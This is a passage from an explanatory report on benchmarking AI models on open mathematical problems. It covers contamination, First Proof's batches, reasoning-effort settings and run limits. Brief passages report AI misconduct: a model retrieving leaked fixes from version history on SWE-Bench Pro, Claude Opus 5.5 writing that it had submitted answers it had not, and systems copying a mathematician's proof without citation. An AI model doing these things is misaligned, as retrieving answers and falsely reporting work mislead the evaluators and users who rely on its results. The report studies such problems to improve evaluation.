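In three of the live-web runs, both proof checkers accepted a solution to one of the ten problems listed as open. This never happened without the live web. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without a published solution, so these acceptances suggest that a problem's listed status was out of date. An evaluator could use a live-web run to look for such problems before the real test.

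### When a model's own family found the solution

AI systems now produce many of the solutions that a benchmark of recently solved problems relies on. OpenFrontiers has 110 such problems, and for 55 of them the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. OpenAI's models account for 46 of those 55. Of the 40 problems in the test, OpenAI's models had solved 21, models from Anthropic, Google and others had solved six, and people had solved 13.

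Yao and colleagues treat a model as exposed to any solution produced by another model from the same company (its "lineage"), even if the solution appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The published cutoff covers public material, but a company has its model's proof before the public does and could use it in training. Related models may also share much of their training, so a second success is not fully independent of the first. A selection effect also favours models related to OpenAI's, even if they were never trained on its proof, because a problem that OpenAI's model solved is on the list because that model could solve it.

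Yao and colleagues remove these problems, along with those solved by the model's cutoff, and call the rest the clean subset. For a model with a cutoff of 30 June 2026, eight of the 40 problems had been solved by then, which leaves 32. OpenAI's models had solved 17 of the 32, so the clean subset for an OpenAI model has 15 problems. Anthropic's models had solved two, so the clean subset for an Anthropic model has 30.

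In closed-book runs where it could stop whenever it chose, GPT-6.1-sol solved two problems, both in its clean subset. It therefore scores 2 of 40 (5%) on the full list and 2 of 15 (13%) on the clean subset. The next table shows how this change of denominator affects a comparison between models under the same conditions.

| Model | Solved, of 40 | Solved, of the clean subset | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
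| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 2 of 33 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 of 30 | 0% |

GPT-6.1-sol's clean rate is twice Kimi-K3's, although each solved two clean problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the highest clean rate because it proved one of only five clean problems. It has so few because its developer published no cutoff and released it on 10 September, so Yao and colleagues had to drop nearly all the problems.

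The subsets also differ in difficulty. People had solved three of the 40 problems with short constructions, and these three account for 44 of the 53 successes without live web access. They make up a fifth of the clean subset for an OpenAI model with a June cutoff, but a tenth of the clean subset for an Anthropic model. The OpenAI model would therefore have a higher success rate on its clean subset even if the two models were equally good at every problem.

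To compare two models, an evaluator should use only the problems that are clean for both. For an OpenAI and an Anthropic model with June cutoffs, that leaves 13 problems if no solution is credited to both companies. This comparison is fairer but very noisy, because one more success would change a model's score by almost eight percentage points.

Systems that combine several companies' models lose even more problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic harness, calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the same rule, it would have to drop the problems that any of the three companies' models had solved.

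### First Proof's unpublished solutions

First Proof avoids much of this because its contributors have already solved the problems and kept the solutions offline. They can also say roughly how hard each solution was to find. The project has run three batches of ten problems.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | February 2026 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
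| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone who wished to | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems officially tested | None | 4 | 5 |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks for wrong answers |
| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 | 10 |

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first batch of questions in early February, as an experiment rather than a benchmark, and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. While preparing the questions, the organisers tried them on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

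In their final tests, the organisers used GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They judged the best answers to questions 9 and 10 correct or essentially correct, and both questions turned out to be closely related to results in the literature. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024. The best answer to question 9 came from a run whose prompt told the model not to search the web, and its proof differed from Kileel's, so the model had not simply copied his work.

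The model's answer to question 10 was better than that of Tamara Kolda, who contributed the question. Kolda searched for the main idea by hand and found it in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited and the organisers' checks had missed.

Martin Hairer, who contributed question 1, had once posted a short note on his homepage sketching a proof. One model quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. This leak did not produce a correct solution, because such a sketch falls well short of a proof.

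OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of the answers were probably correct, including those to questions 9 and 10. It had initially included question 2 but changed its assessment after seeing the official commentary. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The result is therefore not comparable with a score from an unassisted run.

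First Proof tightened its precautions for the second batch of problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). It asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the vendor had agreed to keep no copy of the conversation. Contributors then tried their problems on several leading models under such an agreement, with a limit of 30 minutes. First Proof dropped two candidates at this stage because a model had immediately reduced one to a known result, and a search by a model had found a paper from which the other followed quickly.

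This screening removes problems that are easy for current models as well as problems that have leaked. None of the screening models solved any of the ten that remained. The batch is therefore harder than a random sample of the small results that mathematicians prove in their work, so a score on it probably understates how often a model could help with such results.

The four systems had 24 hours, and seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that referees passed. Problem 2 shows why it is hard to define a leak. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently solved an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He restated the problem for a different kind of map so that nobody could apply his published theorem directly. Before the test, he wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate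 its argument.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Several solutions borrowed his phrasing, his terminology and even the letters he used as labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. Most of the solution was in a published paper, although the problem itself may not have appeared in the training data, as Nature said of the batch.

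Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The three successes are therefore good evidence that AI systems can recognise a relevant argument and adapt it, which is valuable in research, but poor evidence that they could have found the argument themselves. We can tell the difference because Schwartz had explained in advance what each kind of solution would look like.

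Other solutions in the same batch relied less on earlier work. One system solved problem 5, on random differential equations, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks. The system's method differed from theirs and impressed the referees.

First Proof reports that in the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than the corresponding entry solved in June. An entry built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Together, the systems solved all ten problems, if faults in citation and exposition are ignored. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Inadequate citations also make exposure harder to detect, because a referee has to recognise an uncredited source from memory.

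*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the increase of two problems does not show how much the systems improved between June and October.

First Proof publishes the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports after each batch, so later tests on the same problems need the same precautions as any public benchmark. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that when a system called Ansatz attempted the second batch, its developers switched off web search and fetching for every part of the system. That stops the system from looking up solutions online, but it cannot remove anything the underlying model learned in training.

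### How long an open problem stays uncontaminated

If a problem really was open at the model's knowledge cutoff, no related model had solved it and the test ran offline, the model cannot have copied a complete solution. However, a problem thought to be open may have an older solution that was overlooked, as Bloom found with the ten Erdős problems. Even if the problem was open, the literature may contain nearly the whole argument in another setting, as in Schwartz's case.

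The guarantee that the answer was unavailable to the model ends at different times for different tests. If the model can search the live web, the guarantee ends the day someone publishes a solution, whatever the model's training cutoff. If the model works offline, the guarantee lasts until its training data includes the solution. If a company's own model finds the proof, the guarantee may end for that company before publication.

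By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The latest published cutoff among the models Epoch AI had evaluated was June 2026, before any of the conjectures were solved, so the existing scores are unaffected. For later models, Epoch AI suggests dropping the conjectures solved by their cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

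That rule prevents copying but puts earlier models at a disadvantage. Suppose a new model has a cutoff in November 2026. Dropping the 17 solved conjectures leaves 51. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the original 68, and both are among the 17, so its score falls from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51. Any other earlier model would also lose credit for whatever it had solved, because solved conjectures are removed from the list. If the new model then solved two of the 51, the comparison would show an improvement from 0% to 4%, even if the two models were equally capable.

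Running GPT-6 Astra again on the 51 would help a little, since it might solve some it missed the first time, but the set would still lack the conjectures that suited it best. A fairer comparison needs a set of problems that neither model's successes have helped to narrow, which in practice means new problems. First Proof plans to test its next batch in the first half of January 2027.

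## Choosing and reading the reasoning-effort setting

Changing only a model's reasoning effort can greatly change its score. In a test of laboratory measurement described below, Claude Opus 5.5 gave correct ranges for 62% of the quantities at its default setting and for 97% two levels higher. Evaluators have to choose a level when they run an open-problem benchmark, and readers have to know what that level's name means to interpret the result.

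### What an effort level does

A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI hides this working from API customers but bills them for it as output. The effort level influences how much working the model produces. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than at a high level.

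Developers train this behaviour in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarise what the makers of several open-weight models (models anyone can download) have disclosed. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. The developer of Kimi K3 penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during training and penalised it for every token. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, then taught one model to imitate them. All these methods teach a model to vary how much it writes, but as Sun and colleagues point out, none of them guarantees that a higher level does better on a particular problem.

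An explicit thinking budget is a different control from the reasoning-effort setting. According to Google Cloud, users of Gemini 2.5 and earlier models can set an upper limit on the number of thinking tokens. The model may use fewer tokens than the limit allows.

Current models also adjust their reasoning within a level. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls this dynamic thinking, in which the model reasons more about complex requests. Anthropic calls its version adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude determines for each request whether to think at all, and may skip thinking even at the highest level when it is only processing a tool's output. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. An attempt on an open problem can involve hundreds of requests, so choosing the highest level does not ensure long reasoning at every step.

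Effort affects what a model does as well as how long it thinks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that at a higher level, Claude reads more files, checks more of its work and persists longer with a task. At a lower level, it is more inclined to ask the user for information, which is useless in an unattended benchmark run.

Some vendors sell a further mode for hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a standard mode and a "pro" mode that does more work for each answer. The user sets the effort level separately, so a run can use medium effort in pro mode or maximum effort in standard mode. Pro modes, like Google's Deep Think, may run several lines of reasoning and combine them. If so, evaluators are counting several attempts as one, and they should report the mode along with the effort level when they publish a score.

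### Why "high" at one company is not "high" at another

The names of the levels look like a common scale, but vendors offer different sets of them.

| Model | Levels, from lowest to highest | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
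| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |

"High" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, while Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have two levels above it.

Even among one company's models, the same effort level can mean very different amounts of reasoning. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) compared models on the same laboratory tasks. At high effort, the median output was 2,700 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 5,100 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20,800 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also recalibrates the levels between versions of a model, and advises customers moving from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 to test all the levels again.

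Evaluators often respond by running every model at its highest level. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI did this on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest tier, well behind Claude Fable 5. These scores show what each model can do at its top setting, but not how the models compare with equal amounts of reasoning, since GPT-5.5's levels end at xhigh and Fable 5 also has max.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares how well models identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It warns that the gap between two models' scores at their best effort levels can reflect differences in effort as well as capability, and it recommends comparing models only at levels with the same name. That recommendation is hard to accept because "high" can mean 2,700 tokens or 20,800. Plotting each model's score against the tokens it used avoids relying on the names.

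An evaluator can use a default effort setting without noticing. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test script that doesn't set the effort level will run the newer model one level lower. That difference alone could make the newer model look worse than its predecessor.

The default can also affect a ranking. Weston and colleagues found no clear difference between Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at their default settings, but Sonnet's default was high and Opus's was medium. With both at their highest settings, Opus was clearly ahead on the main score.

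### How scores respond to effort

To measure the effect of effort, an evaluator has to run one model at several effort levels and keep the tasks, scaffold, prompt and limits the same. Weston and colleagues did this for several models. In each task, the model received the results of one heating experiment on a simulated plate of unknown material and could design four more. It had to estimate three thermal properties and give a range for each that should contain the true value with 95% probability. It also had a program for simulating the plate, but in 38 of the tasks the program left out some of the plate's physics, such as a glued joint. A model that relied on the program would report a narrow range around a wrong value.

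The table shows how often the stated ranges contained the true values in those 38 tasks. A well-calibrated model would score about 95%.

| Model | Effort | Median output tokens | True value in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium (default) | 3,500 | 62% |
| | high | 5,100 | 76% |
| | xhigh | 47,200 | 97% |
| | max | 75,700 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 2,800 | 80% |
| | medium | 4,100 | 85% |
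| | high (default) | 20,800 | 99% |
| | max | 98,300 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 3,300 | 94% |
| | max | 19,200 | 100% |

The effect of raising the effort setting by one level depends on the starting level. Opus used about nine times as many tokens at xhigh as at high, and most of its improvement came from that step. For Fable, the large increase came between medium and high. An evaluator who tested Opus only at medium and high would have seen a modest gain and could easily have missed the larger one.

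Weston and colleagues also used a stricter score that adds the width of a range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth. On that score, Opus did 28 times better at xhigh than at its default, so it did not improve merely by giving wider ranges. They could no longer detect a difference between Opus at xhigh and GPT-6 Astra at its default. Opus needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach that score, so the two models still differ greatly in efficiency.

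Writing more did not help every model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at max, and its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as much with thinking switched on and did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B didn't improve at their highest settings either, but their output grew by half or less, so they are a weak test of whether longer reasoning helps.

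The gain also depends on the task. In the word-meaning test, GPT-5.5 had little room to improve and rose only from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at xhigh, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), an 85-item test of close visual inspection, raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to xhigh increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. Both models failed to pick out the relevant details in the image, which further reasoning could not supply.

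The gain from higher effort can also depend on how a problem is worded. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a set of large logic problems in two equivalent forms. Raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy from 64.5% to 94.0% on the original form, but only from 53.0% to 65.0% on the other.

All of these tests have known answers, so their results may not carry over to open problems. If a model solves no problems on a list at low effort and two at max, the scores are too low to show how performance changes with effort. A trial on easier problems that people solved after the model's knowledge cutoff would be more informative, provided the model has no web access.

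### When more effort lowers a score, and when it inflates one

Researchers found in 2025 that extra reasoning does not always help. According to Sun and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on several benchmarks, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. Other researchers described models that overthink easy problems, and the phrase "inverse scaling in test-time compute" came into use for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Work from 2026 suggests several reasons why a higher effort setting can lower a score.

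When a model scores lower at a higher effort setting, the cause may often be chance. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol once at each effort level on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. It solved 76 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, where it failed eight that it had solved at high and solved five that it had failed. If each of those 13 changes were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs four times on a different benchmark, models lost tasks at higher effort about as often as chance would predict.

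A fixed token budget can also make scores fall at higher effort. In the laboratory tasks, Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at max than at xhigh because long reasoning used up the limit on input tokens. In 33 of 198 runs at max, the model reached the limit without submitting an answer, and in 16 of those it wrote that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues repeated the 33 runs with twice the limit, the model submitted an answer in 22 of them, and its share of correct ranges rose from 93% to 99%.

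Other declines are harder to dismiss. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer physical mechanisms from images. On the same 200 questions, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is larger than chance would usually produce. A model that looks at more details may also misread more of them and base its answer on the mistakes. The results for each type of apparatus are much less reliable because each type had only ten questions. Sol's fall from 70% to 50% on one type is a difference of two answers.

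Higher effort can also raise a score by making a model more likely to find leaked answers. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix software, and it originally left the correct fixes in the files' version history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. A leak that has little effect at low effort can therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of high effort. Evaluators should check transcripts for retrieval at the highest effort level they use, since a model that doesn't retrieve answers at low effort may still do so at higher effort.

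### Choosing a level

The right level depends on what the score is for. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should start with its highest level and also try the one below. Anthropic recommends max for measuring a model's ceiling, but says that gains above high are uneven for Fable 5.2. In the laboratory tasks, Opus did as well at xhigh as at max for half the cost. To measure what ordinary users get, an evaluator should use the default level and report which level that is. To compare models, an evaluator should test each one at several levels and report the tokens used at each.

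A cheaper approach is to start every problem at the lowest level and retry it at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. Sun and colleagues found that this did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark they tried. On Terminal-Bench it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

Open-problem benchmarks have the verifier this method needs, but the method would save little on them. If a model solves two of 68 problems at low effort, the evaluator still has to run the other 66 at the highest level. The model also gets two attempts at those 66, so the result is not comparable with a score from a single attempt.

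### HorizonMath's settings and scores

HorizonMath shows how effort settings make a published score harder to interpret. It has 113 problems from eight areas of mathematics and physics, which Wang and colleagues sorted into four levels of difficulty. The ten problems at level 0 have known solutions and are there for calibration. The other 103 are unsolved. Wang and colleagues judged that known techniques would probably solve level 1 problems, that level 2 problems need significant new ideas, and that solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. They describe these ratings as a guide rather than a precise measure.

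The evaluation covered nine model configurations. Eight used the highest reasoning effort and the maximum output token limit, which was 128,000 tokens for the open-weight models. The ninth was GPT-5.6 Sol, run at xhigh inside Codex. Each model had one scored attempt per problem. GPT-5.4 Pro got one more query on problems it had already solved, to see whether it could improve its answer further.

| Configuration | Known solution, of 10 | Unsolved, of 103 | Total | Average output tokens per problem |
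|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 13 | 37,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh in Codex | 6 | 4 | 10 | 31,400 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 8 | 40,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 80,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 22,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 61,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 48,400 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 61,300 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 58,900 |

The top score is 13 of 113, or 11.5%, and more than half of it comes from calibration problems, which people had already solved. GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored 70% on the calibration problems and 5.8% on the unsolved ones. Six of the nine configurations solved only calibration problems, so their totals don't measure their ability to find new results.

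Of the six unsolved problems that Sol Max solved, three are at level 1 and three at level 2. One of the level 1 problems is to arrange 128 thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found the best published area, 0.1148, and GPT-5.4 Pro had reduced it to 0.1091. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer was a program that searches for a good arrangement when run, so much of the computing took place after the model had finished writing, and the token count does not include it.

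The table also shows that using the "highest effort" setting does little to standardise how much models write. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than three times as much per problem as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both solved three problems.

### The two GPT-5.6 Sol runs

The difference between Sol Max's 13 and the Codex run's 10 cannot be attributed to effort alone, because OpenAI lists xhigh and max as separate levels for GPT-5.6, but the scaffold changed at the same time. Wang and colleagues would have needed two further runs to separate the two effects.

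| | Outside Codex | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Not run | 10 |
| max | 13 | Not run |

Several quite different explanations fit the two scores that Wang and colleagues observed, 10 at xhigh inside Codex and 13 at max outside it. If Codex makes no difference, going from xhigh to max adds three solutions. If effort makes no difference, using Codex reduces the score by three. Codex could also help. If it adds two solutions and max adds five, the model would solve eight problems at xhigh outside Codex and 15 at max inside it, and the observed scores would still be 10 and 13.

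Codex may well have affected how the model worked, since the compliance checker rejected about three times as many answers from that run as from Sol Max. The output limit may also have differed, because Wang and colleagues state the maximum limit only for the other eight configurations.

The gap could also be due to chance, because each configuration had only one attempt per problem. Even if Sol Max solved every problem that the Codex run solved and three more, two equally good configurations that differed on three problems would have all three differences in the same direction a quarter of the time.

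The missing runs would not cost much. At 37,100 tokens per problem, a run over the whole list would produce about 4.2 million output tokens, which would cost about $105 at an assumed price of $25 per million. A run in Codex would also incur charges for rereading its own history.

### Why failed runs used more tokens

Wang and colleagues report that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every model whose averages they give.

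| Model | Successful runs, average tokens | Failed runs, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 18,400 | 39,900 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30,100 | 40,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 23,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 82,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24,700 | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18,200 | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43,500 | 59,200 |

Successful runs can be shorter than failed ones even if thinking longer does not hurt. A model usually stops when it finds an answer it accepts, so a successful run tends to end early. If it finds none, it keeps trying until it gives up or reaches a limit. Easier problems are also more likely to produce short, successful runs.

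An invented example shows that failed runs can be longer than successful ones even when extra reasoning helps. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and cannot solve 80 of them. On each of the other 20, it has a 25% chance of finding the solution in every 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and it stops after 60,000. It will solve about 16 problems. Its successful runs will average about 27,000 tokens, and every failed run will take 60,000. An evaluator who concluded that long reasoning was harmful and stopped the model at 30,000 tokens would reduce the score from about 16 to about 12.

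To find out whether longer reasoning hurts, the evaluator has to run the same model on the same problems at different effort levels, several times each, as in the laboratory tasks. Comparing long and short runs after the fact mixes the effect of length with the effect of problem difficulty.

HorizonMath's token counts also show that models can give up early on the hardest problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed runs averaged 79,100 tokens on the calibration problems and 54,800 at level 3, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 101,700 to 73,900. GPT-5.4 Pro used 51,200 tokens per problem at level 1 but only 26,900 at level 3. The three open-weight models whose reasoning Wang and colleagues analysed also switched strategies most often at level 3. GLM 5.1, for example, switched about once per 1,000 tokens on the calibration problems and three times per 1,000 at level 3.

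In one failed attempt on a calibration problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" and submitted a guess. Its reasoning also hinted at time pressure, although neither the instructions nor the problem mentioned a time limit. Even at the highest effort setting, a model that fails may have stopped well before using all its available tokens.

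## Setting limits on tokens, time and money

Some runs fail because the model gives up, and others because they reach the evaluator's limit. Of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts at FrontierMath Erdős, 66 ended at the spending limit without a proof, so the model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

### Five limits on a run

Up to five limits can apply to the same run.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
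|---|---|---|
| Output token limit on one response | The text of one reply, including hidden reasoning | 128,000 tokens for Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| Token cap on a whole run | All requests and replies together | 1,000,000 tokens on FrontierMath |
| Context window | The text a model can take in at once | Set by the vendor |
| Time limit | Hours of work | 72 hours on OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős |
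| Spending cap | The cost of the run at the vendor's prices | $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős |

The per-response limit matters most in tests that allow only one response, because a model can use it all up on reasoning before it writes an answer. An agent that reaches the limit can usually continue in its next request.

A token cap on the whole run can leave less room for new writing when a model works in many short steps. Epoch AI counts both input and output towards FrontierMath's million-token limit, and an agent normally sends its whole history with every request. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens at each step, and the scaffold counts the full input every time. After 11 steps, the model has written 110,000 tokens and received 550,000 as input. The total is 660,000, the point at which FrontierMath forces it to submit an answer. Writing the same 110,000 tokens in one step would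 have used a sixth as many tokens. Spending caps penalise short steps less, because vendors charge less for input than for output.

The context window includes the model's own earlier work, so a long run eventually fills it. Many scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary so that the run can continue. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI gives each run a million output tokens and compacts the history when needed. Compaction can lose information. If the summary leaves out why an approach failed, the model may try it again.

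When a run has both a time limit and a spending cap, usually only one of them ends up restricting it. FrontierMath Erdős allows each attempt 72 hours and $300. GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, an attempt would reach the spending cap after about 20 hours. A model that cost less than about $4 an hour would reach the time limit first.

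### Truncated runs

Truncation occurs when a limit stops a model before it has finished. Evaluators normally score a truncated run as a failure, even if the model had nearly completed a proof. On FrontierMath, a missing answer earns zero, just like a wrong one. Forcing the model to submit an answer before the hard limit recovers some of these points, since it may already have a good guess. This would help much less on a Lean benchmark, where the checker rejects any unfinished proof.

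Technical failures can have the same effect. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, timeouts and network errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI scored those attempts without retrying them, which generally meant marking them wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the published score alone does not rule it out. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI retried failed attempts at least ten times and still had to mark three of the 48 problems wrong, so the model's 19% could have been at most 25%. Readers can work out such ranges only if the evaluator reports how many runs ended without an answer.

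### The 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about output limits began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

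The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with up to 64,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point, they began to reason less as the puzzles grew, although most runs were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation in reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mostly measured output limits. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so readers can compare the length of the answer with the limit.

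| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could list the moves for 13 disks within the limit, however well it reasoned. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

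The output limit does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. It leaves room for solutions of up to 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. An earlier version of the reply had put the ceiling at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because it assumed that they wrote out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Commenters pointed out that they did not. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop before reaching the limit because they predict that the answer will be too long. For example, one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

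In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, about 400 tokens into the list. Neither truncation nor a decision to stop early explains an illegal move at that point. The models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm.

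In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no response had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. The Apple paper tested different models, but this result suggests that shorter answers would not have kept those models from failing.

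Both sides first drew broader conclusions than the evidence supports. The token limit made the largest puzzles impossible, but the failures at eight disks were mistakes in carrying out a long procedure. A model can have learned the algorithm, as the short programs suggest, and still make such mistakes. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves without an error in only about 8% of attempts.

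Another of the Apple puzzles, which involves taking pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, had a simpler fault. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original experiment counted these impossible cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, and noted that performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so a longer solution is not always harder to find.

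These models are all long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to open problems. The Lean version of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture has 1.2 million lines, so no run capped at a million output tokens could write it. An evaluator who knows roughly how long a solution might be can make this check before paying for a run.

### Checking whether a limit was binding

A limit is binding if the model would have done better without it. The simplest check is to count the runs that ended at the limit. If three of 100 runs did, a higher limit would add at most three percentage points, as long as the limit did not change how the model worked. If half the runs ended at the limit, the score could be far lower than it would be without one.

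In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget from 100,000 to the present one million because models were increasingly exceeding it. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Other models from that period have scores only under the old budget, so comparing them with newer models partly measures the difference in budget.

This check is less informative for agents that keep working until they succeed or reach a limit. The agents in OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős work this way, so nearly every failure ends at a limit, even on problems far beyond the model's ability. For these agents, the cost of successful runs is more useful. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions used 73% and 82% of the $300 budget, so a slightly larger budget may have produced more. In OEIS Open, the average successful run cost between $6 and $10 under a $50 cap, depending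 on the model, although the most expensive cost $47.

The most direct check is to raise the limit and rerun the truncated attempts, as Weston and colleagues did in their laboratory tasks. If the evaluator can't rerun them all, rerunning a random sample will give an estimate.

### The OEIS Open spending curve

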